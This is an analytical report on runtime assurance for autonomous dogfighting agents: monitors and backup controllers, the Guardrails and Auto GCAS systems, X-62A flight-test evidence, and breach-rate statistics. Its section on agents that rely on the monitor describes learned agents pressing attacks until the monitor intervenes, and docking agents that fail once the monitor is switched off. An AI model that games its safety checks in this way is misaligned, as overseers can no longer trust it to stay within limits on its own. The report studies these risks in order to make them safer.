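The safety trips are one example of runtime assurance, which pairs an untrusted controller, here the agent, with a backup simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A monitor watches the aircraft, and a switching rule determines which controller flies it. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 airliner as an example. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the envelope of that simpler design.

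The monitor does not depend on how the agent works. Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore verify the monitor and the backup once, rather than every time the agent changes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until someone can prove the necessary properties of neural networks directly. Hobbs, who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on safe autonomy, gives a practical reason for using it in *Agility Matters* (Zacharias, 2024). An agent's flight in the X-62A convinced her that traditional verification would not let the Air Force use the technology quickly. She and her colleagues still expect engineers to have some confidence in the agent before they add a monitor.

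### Predicting whether an escape is still possible

A monitor that waits for the agent to breach a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Braking at 1 g, it would have had to start about 330 feet away. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still prevent a breach if it took over now.

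For an aircraft, the monitor can find out by simulating the escape many times a second. The aircraft is still recoverable if

h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and x(T) is in B

where x(t) is the predicted state of the aircraft t seconds into the escape, h is the margin to the nearest limit, T is the length of the forecast, and B is a set of states in which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. A car can simply stop, but a fighter has to keep moving, so B might consist of level circles in clear airspace. Without the second condition, the monitor could approve an escape that ended just short of a mountain.

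The agent flies as long as the aircraft passes this test with a small margin, and the backup takes over when the margin runs out. A longer forecast lets the monitor detect more escapes, which gives the agent more freedom, but it also has larger prediction errors.

If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, the agent may head straight back towards the limit, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. One remedy is to hold the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. Another is to blend the two sets of commands, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their software, Guardrails, sends the aircraft

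(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where h is now the smallest margin along the predicted escape and β determines how abruptly the backup takes over. With β set to 1, for illustration, the backup has 5 percent of the control when h is 3, half when h is 0.7, and all of it when h reaches zero.

Guardrails flew on the X-62A in September 2024 while a human pilot tried to break the limits. It completed all 14 test points over five flights. The pilot could not push the aircraft below 18,700 feet, above 22,700 feet or into forbidden airspace. The load exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the software capped the load it commanded and the aircraft briefly overshot the command. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. A stronger backup would have reduced the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues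 chose to leave the pilot more control.

These flights are good evidence that a monitor can hold a fighter at a limit against an uncooperative pilot, but weaker evidence that it can do the same with a dogfighting agent, which turns at up to 9 g and may change its commands dozens of times a second. The mathematical guarantee also applies to a simplified model of an aircraft, with no angle of attack and no wind. Singletary and colleagues left the problem of avoiding other aircraft to future work.

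### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the longest public record of any runtime assurance system on a fighter. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The untrusted controller is the human pilot, who can lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path would come within a buffer above the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.

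Suppose an F-16 is diving at 60 degrees and 500 miles an hour. It loses about 2,000 feet in a steady 5 g pull-up, and another 635 feet if it first needs a second to roll upright. The recovery must therefore begin at least 2,600 feet above the ground. Starting much earlier would annoy a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the pilots' ratings that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In this dive, the system should therefore act between about 3,550 and 2,600 feet.

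Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* gives a later total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure over 103 test flights. That result alone gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in such conditions was below about one in 560. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent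 98 percent of crashes in which a controllable F-16 flies into the ground.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is required not to start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, because the manoeuvre could cause a loss of control. Long turning fights often slow aircraft and raise their angle of attack, so a hard deck well above the ground is still necessary.

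Engineers have begun to train backups as well. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues trained a policy to steer a simulated jet trainer away from terrain. It receives distances to the ground at 256 points ahead of the aircraft, checks for collisions up to ten seconds away, and commands the ailerons and elevator. It can turn towards open space, whereas the F-16's system always pulls straight up. Sevgili and colleagues report that company experts approved of the system, but they give no success rate. The training reward subtracts 250 points both for hitting the ground and for exceeding the limit on negative g, so these penalties don't train the policy to choose an overload over a crash.

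A learned backup also loses the main advantage of runtime assurance, a trusted part simple enough to verify. It might work as a middle layer, with a conventional pull-up as the final backup.

### Avoiding another aircraft

Unlike the ground, an opponent moves and may turn into the escape path. The Air Force's experimental Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System therefore considers nine possible manoeuvres instead of one. If both aircraft carry such a system, there are 81 combinations of manoeuvres, some of which would bring the aircraft closer together. The system also needs up-to-date information about the other aircraft. When Auto GCAS had saved 11 pilots, AFRL reported that a combined ground-and-air system was close to service on the F-16 and F-35, except for one technical gap in the data link.

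Timing is the other difficulty. Take the closure rate of 1,760 feet per second from the X-62A's head-on engagements, and suppose that one aircraft has to move 500 feet sideways with an 8 g turn, an acceleration of about 258 feet per second squared. The time t this takes comes from

500 = ½ × 258 × t²

which gives 1.97 seconds. In that time the range shrinks by about 3,470 feet, so the turn has to begin roughly 3,500 feet away. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials reached only 3,000 feet. A monitor that enforced the 500-foot bubble would end a direct head-on attack before the agent could fire a shot.

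This calculation assumes that the aircraft reaches 8 g at once, needs no time to roll into the turn and gets no help from the other pilot. It also treats the closure rate as constant, although the rate falls slightly as the aircraft turns. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Situation | Time needed | Range at which the turn must begin |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft holds its course | 2.0 s | 3,470 ft |
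| The agent's aircraft needs half a second to roll first | 2.5 s | 4,350 ft |
| The aircraft are already due to pass 300 feet apart | 1.2 s | 2,190 ft |
| Both aircraft turn at 8 g, in opposite directions | 1.4 s | 2,450 ft |
| The other aircraft turns at 5 g towards the same side | 3.2 s | 5,660 ft |
| The other aircraft turns at 8 g towards the same side | No limit | No range is enough |

The opponent's behaviour matters more than anything the agent's aircraft can do. A monitor designed for a cooperative opponent might wait until 2,450 feet, which is more than 1,000 feet too late if the opponent flies straight on, while one designed for the worst case would never allow a head-on approach. Agreed rules for passing at the merge are part of the safety system because, as long as both sides follow them, engineers can exclude the last two rows of the table.

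*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a monitor of this kind in simulation. The monitor supervised a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, as it flew a detailed model of the X-62A. The monitor worked on that model after its designers tuned it, but avoiding a collision with an opponent who is trying to win is harder than avoiding traffic.

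### False alarms and bad data

Making a monitor more sensitive means it misses fewer dangers but reacts more often to ones that aren't there. Auto GCAS's designers worried so much about these false alarms that they ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

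Engineers can accept more false alarms when an agent is flying than when a human is, because an agent can't become annoyed and switch off its monitor. But each unnecessary safety trip still ends a test, and a sudden automatic turn near another aircraft can create the danger it was meant to prevent.

Bad position data can cause both kinds of error. Auto GCAS checks its own sensors and stays inactive if a supporting system has failed, because a wrong reading of which way is up could make it pull an inverted aircraft into the ground. The pilot then has no protection until the fault clears.

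*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared two ways of handling false satellite positions. The simulation had about 65 delivery drones in the air at a time, flown by a policy that had learned to keep them 100 metres apart by changing their speed. An adversary falsified the positions by up to 60 metres to hide approaching traffic. Both methods first worked out the most dangerous arrangement of drones that fitted the false data. One method then overrode any command that looked unsafe in that arrangement, while the other gave the policy that arrangement as input and let it respond.

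Overriding commands barely helped. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the override looking only one second ahead and disrupting avoidance plans that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. Correcting the inputs cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per simulation to 0.02. When the data were accurate, however, the correction raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per simulation because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist.

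The result does not apply directly to dogfights. Those drones had learned only to avoid each other, whereas a dogfighting agent also learns that close shots do more damage. If a filter made an opponent seem closer than it was, the agent might attack. Zongo and Wei also acknowledge that overriding commands has an advantage, because engineers can prove properties of the override without having to trust the policy.

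### Conflicting overrides

An aircraft with several protections can receive incompatible commands. A pull-up that avoids the ground may steer it toward another aircraft above, and avoiding that aircraft may take it outside the test range. A load limit can also block an escape if engineers apply it to every command. The 4 g cap from the Guardrails tests, for example, would prevent the 5 g pull-up that Auto GCAS depends on.

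Guardrails avoids some of these conflicts by combining its position limits into one margin, set by whichever limit is closest, and using a single backup manoeuvre for all of them. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from forbidden airspace. In one test the pilot flew towards the wall and the floor at the same time, and the software banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while raising its nose enough to stay above the floor. A level turn would not be a reliable escape from another fighter, which might be turning the same way. To add that hazard, engineers would have to find a manoeuvre that works against all the limits at once, or decide in advance which limit the aircraft may break. Most would presumably accept overloading the aircraft or briefly leaving the test range to prevent a collision.

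### Agents that rely on the monitor

An agent trained with a monitor, like one whose dangerous commands are blocked, may not learn to avoid danger by itself. If the monitor always breaks off a dangerous pass in time, without reducing the agent's reward, the agent may press every attack until the monitor intervenes. No published experiment appears to have measured this in dogfighting agents, but the risk follows from how reinforcement learning works. Something similar may happen to people. Sevgili and colleagues cite a study of trust in Auto GCAS that raised the possibility that novice pilots could become complacent.

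An agent that relied on the monitor to keep it within limits would breach them more often, because the monitor sometimes fails. If the monitor misses one danger in a thousand, an agent that needs rescuing once in a hundred fights will breach a limit about once in 100,000 fights, while one that needs rescuing in every fight will do so about once in 1,000.

As with blocked commands, a penalty for each intervention would discourage the agent from depending on the monitor. Engineers can also test the agent in simulation with the monitor switched off, and track how often the monitor intervenes in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest counting activations to compare how intrusive different monitors are. Comparing the counts for successive versions of an agent under the same monitor would show whether the agent was coming to depend on it.

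## What have flight tests of restricted agents shown?

Agents have flown full-sized jets since December 2022. The ACE programme's flights in 2022 and 2023 are the most useful for judging behavioural limits, because they included close-range fights against a crewed F-16 and officials commented publicly on whether the agents kept to the rules. Most later flights tested something else, such as a new sensor or a different aircraft.

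### From the simulator to the aircraft

Shield AI tested its agents in three stages. The agents first fought in simulations that modelled the aircraft's physics in detail, while engineers checked that they behaved as expected. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the agents' software then ran on real aircraft hardware in simulated flight. This stage can expose delays and small numerical differences that never appear on a development computer, such as the rounding differences that turned some of Lockheed Martin's simulated wins into losses. Agents that passed both stages flew the X-62A under supervision.

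Readiness for live flight depended partly on whether the agent met Shield AI's combat targets, which were to score a kill in more than 90 percent of the fights it started on offense and to be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on defense. The company also scored how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used hard turns and how accurately it aimed.

How hard the combat targets are to meet depends heavily on the opponent. If an agent fought an exact copy of itself, one would start on the defensive whenever the other started on the offensive. An agent that killed its copy in 91 percent of offensive starts would therefore be killed in 91 percent of defensive ones and badly miss the second target. An agent can meet both targets only against clearly weaker opponents. Shield AI does not name the opponents it used, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the standard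 was.

Shield AI also gives no target for fights that start on equal terms, with the aircraft nose to nose. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials flew most dangerously from that position. The company may well have had a target for these fights, since the later flights included them.

An agent would need to win 29 fights in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it wins more than 90 percent of its fights. A simulator can run that many fights in moments, while a flight test would need many sorties, so the targets almost certainly refer to the agent's performance in simulation. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that agents moved to live flight only when simulations showed they were routinely safe.

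DARPA had planned an intermediate step with scaled-down aircraft. In DARPA's account of the first flights, Hefron, the programme manager, said that using the X-62A let the programme skip that step and saved a year or more. The agents' first mistakes outside a simulator would therefore happen with people on board, which made the safety pilots and safety trips more important.

### The ACE flights

In December 2022 the agents from all four developers flew the X-62A over several days. Each flight included many tests, with varied starting conditions, simulated opponents and simulated weapons. According to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023), an agent had flown the aircraft for more than 17 hours by February 2023. These flights could test whether an agent respected limits on load, speed and altitude. They were a weaker test of whether it kept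 a safe distance from other aircraft, because flying too close to a simulated opponent endangers nobody.

The X-62A first fought a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that the team started with defensive fights, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements.

The order makes sense because each step gave the agent more influence over the distance between the aircraft. The human pilot largely decides how close to come when attacking the agent from behind, and the agent makes that decision when it attacks. In a nose-to-nose engagement, both aircraft affect the distance and have only a few seconds to correct a mistake.

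The team revised its software throughout the campaign. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, Valpiani said that engineers uploaded changes while the aircraft waited to take off and the crew switched versions of the same agent in flight, between sets of fights.

Accounts differ on what the total of 21 flights includes. According to DefenseScoop, the Defense Department's update put the total at 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, which would include at least the first dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfighting began. The department's figure is more likely to be right because it comes from the programme itself. The number of flights against a real opponent is not public.

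### How close and how fast

Karlen said that in the nose-to-nose engagements the aircraft "got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". She did not say whether that was the speed of one aircraft or the combined speed of both.

The 1,200 miles an hour was almost certainly the two aircraft's combined speed. Two fighters would reach it by flying towards each other at 600 miles an hour, which is a plausible speed for the X-62A. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet the following year. Even at 9 g, an aircraft flying at 1,200 miles an hour would have a turning radius of about two miles. At 600 the radius is about half a mile, which suits a fight within visual range much better.

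Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the X-62A as flying at Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound. This looks like the figure of 1,200 miles an hour, rounded up and attributed to a single aircraft. That speed is between about Mach 1.6 and Mach 1.8, depending on altitude.

The speed also affects what "as close as 2,000 feet" can mean, because closure rate falls to zero when two aircraft are closest. If they were still closing at 1,200 miles an hour when 2,000 feet apart, they came closer a moment later. If 2,000 feet was the closest they came, they flew past each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

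Karlen's wording fits the second reading better. In that case, the aircraft passed 2,000 feet apart, which is twice the X-62A's 1,000-foot separation limit and at least twenty times the distance in the closest passes of the AlphaDogfight final. Even if the opponent had made a surprise 9 g turn towards the agent 2.6 seconds before the pass, the gap would not have fallen below 1,000 feet. This was a sensible margin for a first attempt, but it means the passes provide little evidence of how the agent would behave close to the limit.

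On the first reading, the aircraft were 1.1 seconds from meeting or passing. A 9 g turn moves an aircraft less than 200 feet sideways in that time. If the agent alone turned away, the two could have stayed 1,000 feet apart only if they were already due to pass about 800 feet apart. This reading would make the test much harder, and judging the result would require knowing how far apart the aircraft actually passed.

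### What officials reported about safety

In *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, Daleo reports that DARPA announced the agents had followed all the training rules. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the agent, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either.

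These statements are worth taking seriously because the people in both aircraft would have been the first to suffer from an unsafe agent, and several officials gave consistent accounts. But the statements leave out some of the ways a flight can go wrong.

The statement about the switch covers only takeovers by a pilot. The X-62A's safety trips can also disconnect an agent automatically, and the crew of either aircraft can call off a fight. Nobody has published how often either happened. A fight that ended with a "terminate" call as the range fell towards 1,000 feet could count as one in which nobody touched the switch.

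It is also unclear which limits DARPA meant by "training rules". If it meant the Air Force's ordinary 500-foot bubble, an agent could have passed 800 feet from the F-16 and broken the X-62A's own limit without violating the training rules.

A clean record also depends on what the testers count as a breach. Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate for Guardrails, even though the aircraft briefly exceeded its load limit. They disclose the overshoots, so readers can judge whether these matter. The ACE team has not published comparable measurements.

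Officials also withheld the results of the fights, citing national security. This makes the safety claims harder to assess because, as the training experiments showed, an agent can stay within its limits by avoiding the fight. Valpiani defined trust as achieving the objectives of a dogfight while complying with its norms, but the public has evidence only about compliance. In December 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether those fights took place in the air or in a simulator.

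Hefron said the September tests aimed to establish a way to test agents safely in air combat. The flights are good evidence that they did, but much weaker evidence that the agents would rarely break a rule if the tests continued.

### What 21 flights can establish

Suppose that all 21 flights passed without a breach, that each had the same chance p of containing one, and that the flights were independent. The chance of seeing no breach at all is then (1 − p)²¹. Setting this to 5 percent gives

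(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.13

The record would therefore be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a breach on up to 13 percent of flights. An agent with a 5 percent chance of breaking a rule on each flight would still have had a 34 percent chance of completing the whole campaign without a breach.

The answer changes a great deal with what counts as a trial.

| Trials without a breach | Number | Highest breach rate still compatible |
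|---|---|---|
| All flights, treated as alike | 21 | 13% of flights |
| Flights against a real aircraft, if there were five | 5 | 45% of flights |
| A single flight by one version of an agent | 1 | 95% of flights |
| Individual fights, if each flight had ten | 210 | 1.4% of fights |

The second row matters most for separation, because the December 2022 flights had no real opponent. The five flights are only an illustration. The third row shows how little evidence exists for any one version of the software if every change counts as making a new agent. That standard is too strict, since most changes were presumably small and engineers made many of them to improve the agent. But earlier flights are only partial evidence that a later version is safe, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another.

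The last row overstates the evidence because fights on the same flight share an aircraft, a human opponent, the weather and usually a plan. Ten of them provide less evidence than ten fights on different days.

Hefron said the team ran into no major issues in the first flights. If that covers all 17 hours that Lockheed Martin reported, then by a similar calculation it is compatible with a rate of one major issue every 5.7 hours.

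Collisions would be even harder to rule out. Valpiani pointed out that human pilots have had dozens of mid-air collisions in F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades, but air forces fly so many mock fights that the rate per flight must be very low. If the rate were one in 100,000, an agent would have to complete about 300,000 flights without a collision to show that it was at least as safe.

The upper limit on the breach rate should have fallen since 2023. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that AI systems routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range. A record of 300 flights without a breach would lower the limit to 1 percent, but neither the number of flights nor the number of breaches is public.

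Publishing the closest distance in each fight would be even more useful than publishing a count. Suppose that in 20 nose-to-nose passes the closest distance averaged 2,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 300 feet. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about one pass in 2,300 would come within 1,000 feet. If we knew only that none of the 20 came that close, the rate could plausibly be up to 14 percent. The lower estimate may be too low, because a dangerous pass is more likely to result from an unusual fault than from ordinary variation. But the measurements would still show whether the agent normally flew far from the limit or just outside it.

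### Where flight differed from simulation

Hefron noted differences from simulation after the December 2022 flights, and still described gaps after the September 2023 fights. Valpiani told Defense One that some of the agents' behaviour had differed from what the team expected. Neither Hefron nor Valpiani gave examples.

The clearest public example comes from Shield AI, whose agent closed in too fast for a gunshot until engineers added a limit to its training. The agent had presumably already met the company's combat targets when pilots noticed the problem. It would not have shown up in the agent's kill rate, because a fast, unstable approach can still end in a kill.

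After the flights, Shield AI's engineers and the test pilots discussed whether the agent had made the right decisions at the right time, how well it coped with an unpredictable opponent, and whether the pilots could anticipate what it would do. Predictability directly affects safety because a safety pilot who can't anticipate a manoeuvre will take longer to recognise that it has gone wrong, or may take over from an agent that was flying safely.

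Lockheed Martin engineers have since developed software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. They built it for Have Remy, the missile-evasion project on the X-62A, but the company has not published the monitor's results. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) also reports that engineers could recreate behaviour from the real flights in the simulator, then correct the agent and test the new version within hours. This helps diagnose a fault that has already appeared, but it doesn't show that the simulator would have predicted the fault.

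### Flights since 2023

Few of the later flights tested behavioural limits, and the one with detailed results had a human at the controls.

| Flights | Opponent or threat | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A with Kendall aboard, May 2024 | Crewed jet | Capability |
| L-29 jet trainer, announced June 2024 | Virtual aircraft | Capability |
| X-62A with Guardrails, September 2024 | None | Limits, with a human pilot |
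| X-62A, Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missiles | Capability within set limits |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, completed April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Capability |
| X-62A, HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | Not published | Limits and new equipment |
| F-16s with autonomy kits, from July 2026 | Not published | Equipment and capability |
| Gripen E, announced November 2026 | Not published | Capability beyond visual range |

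#### Tests of limits

The Guardrails flights are the best public example of how to test a limit, because the pilot deliberately tried to break it. In one test he kept trying for ten minutes, and the software repeatedly took control and gave it back. The flights also revealed faults that would not show up in a count of breaches. The software began to intervene rather early as the aircraft approached the altitude floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The software did not control airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent the speed loss. In a dogfight, software that kept an aircraft above the altitude floor but left it slow could make it an easy target.

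HAVE HOLIDAYS came closer to testing limits on an agent. In the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler writes that the Test Pilot School tested improved safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits set by their users. In the same programme, engineers installed new chips for processing sensor data and an agent from an outside developer. According to a photo caption in the article, a crew completed a test mission on 29 April 2026.

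The Air Force has not published which limits the rules covered, how the rules worked or whether they succeeded. It is also unclear whether they restrained the new agent. Kohler lists the agent and the safety rules as separate parts of the programme, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* describes the agent as a means of testing the rules. If the agent stayed well inside its limits throughout, the rules may never have been triggered. A convincing test would send an agent towards each limit many times and record how often the rules were triggered and how close the aircraft came to the limit.

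Have Remy tested whether an agent could dodge missiles while staying within limits on load and speed. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agent pulled just under 6 g, "right at the aircraft's limit", and stayed above its minimum speeds in more than 100 test points. An F-16 can pull 9 g, so the limit of about 6 g was presumably specific to these tests. Flying just below the limit is expected if an agent benefits from turning hard but is penalized for exceeding it.

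Autonomy Global also reports that the pilots did not have to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with Aerospace America's report that the crew took back control whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters. Aerospace America may have been describing the procedure rather than actual events, or Autonomy Global may have been describing only the successful runs. If all 100 test points were independent, alike and free of breaches, the breach rate would be below about 3 percent, but that claim would not be possible if the crew had to take over even a few times.

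#### Tests of capability

Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that the agents responded to a "simulated threat" and that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Copp and Shield AI both describe a crewed jet as the opponent, so the threat was probably a real aircraft playing the enemy. The flight showed that the Air Force was confident in its precautions, but as a single demonstration with a senior official aboard, it added very little evidence about how often agents break their limits.

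Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes an agent that flew an L-29 against a virtual aircraft, with eight test cases per flight. The agent commanded only heading, speed and altitude, and other software moved the control surfaces. This restricts the agent because it can request a new heading but can't command an abrupt roll. It also leaves the agent without much of the fine control that the AlphaDogfight agents used to aim.

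HAVE HEAT tested whether an agent could work with a real sensor. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the agent used an infrared pod to track a live T-38 and steer the X-62A into intercept position 27 times in eight flights. The company does not say how many attempts failed. Kohler, chief spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that human operators had locked on to the target in the earlier dogfights, but in HAVE HEAT the agent did so itself.

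That change affects how engineers can enforce a separation limit, because the limit depends on distance, and an infrared sensor measures a target's direction but usually has to infer its distance. Lockheed Martin does not say how the agent obtained the distance or how close the two aircraft came. A radar measures distance directly, and the Air Force expected to finish installing one on the X-62A by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests to follow in early 2027.

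The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, a fighter already in military service. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range, after millions of hours of simulated flight. Saab says it built safety and control into the development process from the start, but it has not published the limits or reported any breaches. Fights at that range would reveal little about close passes anyway, because the aircraft may never come near each other.

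The converted F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began flying in June 2026 as part of the Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model (VENOM) programme. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the early flights checked that the aircraft worked properly with the new equipment, and that an agent took control about a month later while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit. DARPA announced the flights as a milestone for the equipment needed to develop agents, and gave no results on behavioural limits.

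DARPA says engineers automated the converted F-16s' flight controls and sensors without changing the jets' core software, and that the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Leaving that software unchanged preserves the evidence from its earlier use. The ACE team similarly preserved earlier evidence by leaving the X-62A's safety trips unmodified, but DARPA has not said whether the F-16s have anything equivalent. If they don't, the low risk rating of the ACE flights would not apply to them, even with the same agent on board.

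## What do the limits cost in combat, and should they be lifted in war?

To measure how a limit affects combat performance, researchers would fly the same agent with and without it, against the same opponents from the same starting positions, and compare wins, losses and breaches. No published air-combat study appears to have done this for the separation bubble or the ban on head-on gun attacks. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials withheld the X-62A agents' win-loss ratio, but even that ratio would cover only fights flown under limits. Shield AI's claim to win 99.9 percent of engagements, in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, has the same weakness. Neither figure can show a limit's effect without a win rate from fights flown without that limit.

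### What simulated dogfights suggest

The closest evidence comes from Lockheed Martin's tests for the AlphaDogfight Trials. Pope and colleagues flew thirteen versions of their full agent against two opponents, with 100 fights per pairing. The aggressive shooter was rewarded more for close hits, while the conservative shooter was rewarded about equally across most of the gun's range. The published results add up to 401 wins and 691 losses in 1,300 fights for the conservative shooter, and 355 wins and 762 losses for the aggressive shooter. Valuing close shots less did not reduce wins in these tests. But neither shooter had to keep its distance, and both attacked head-on, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a 500-foot bubble.

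The results also depended on the starting position. The aggressive shooter did better in fights that began head-to-head with an advantage, while the control-zone policy, which lost points for being in front of its opponent, did better from neutral positions. A ban on frontal attacks might therefore hurt an agent's performance most in fights that begin head-to-head.

The team trained one version of its policy selector without the penalty for flying low. Over 300 fights, that version's wins exceeded its losses by 91. Two later versions, which had the penalty and used the same three low-level policies, had margins of 119 and 126. Removing the penalty brought no visible gain, but the earlier version also lacked the penalty for poor pointing, which may explain most of the difference.

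*Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also found that a moderate limit on accidents improved the win-loss ratio. But both studies limited something that loses fights anyway. Passing close to another aircraft doesn't lose the fight in these simulators, so a separation limit could be a much greater handicap in combat.

An opponent can also exploit the limits. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested a trained agent against eight versions of a scripted opponent, some of which had a built-in protection against flying too low. That protection affected the results more than any other feature, and the paper reports that the agent learned to use it to defeat the opponent. An enemy who knew that an agent always pulled up at 10,000 feet could use that limit in the same way.

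### What other machines suggest

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, made the direct comparison, but on simpler tasks. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then tested each agent with a runtime assurance monitor on and off. In the docking task, the monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened near the target:

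maximum speed = 0.2 + 0.002 × distance

in metres and seconds. This resembles the closure limit that pilots suggested for the X-62A. The results below come from one docking task, one learning algorithm and a monitor that checks a precomputed set of safe states.

| How the agents trained | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off | Average steps, on | Average steps, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 451 | 261 |
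| No monitor, penalty for breaches | 67% | 68% | 763 | 759 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 349 | 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 710 | 703 |

The monitor had almost no effect on the penalised agents, because they rarely triggered it. Obeying the limit did slow agents down. Agents trained with the monitor but no penalty finished in 230 steps when the monitor was off, and broke a limit in about 155 of them. With the monitor on, they took 349 steps. The agents penalised for interventions took about 700, so their learned caution added more delay than the limit itself required. The reward function gave no bonus for docking quickly, which may be why they were so slow. In a dogfight, an agent that took twice as long to reach a firing position might never reach it.

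Another type of monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre at every step. Agents trained with it, and without penalties for its interventions, docked successfully 92 percent of the time when it was on and 34 percent when it was off. Hamilton and colleagues found that such dependence formed in only some training runs, and that penalising interventions made it less likely. Auto GCAS and Guardrails also work by predicting an escape, so the finding matters for aircraft. If an agent depends on its monitor, switching the monitor off in war could make it fight worse.

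The docking numbers do not transfer to combat, because a docking target does not turn, shoot or try to exploit the speed limit. Later work supports the general finding, though. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), disabling the monitor and its penalty made simulated controllers for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor perform worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an ideal filter, which blocks every unsafe action and restricts the learner as little as possible, does not reduce long-run performance. The proof compares the filtered agent with the best agent that obeys the same limits, so it does not show how much the limits would hurt performance against an opponent that ignores them.

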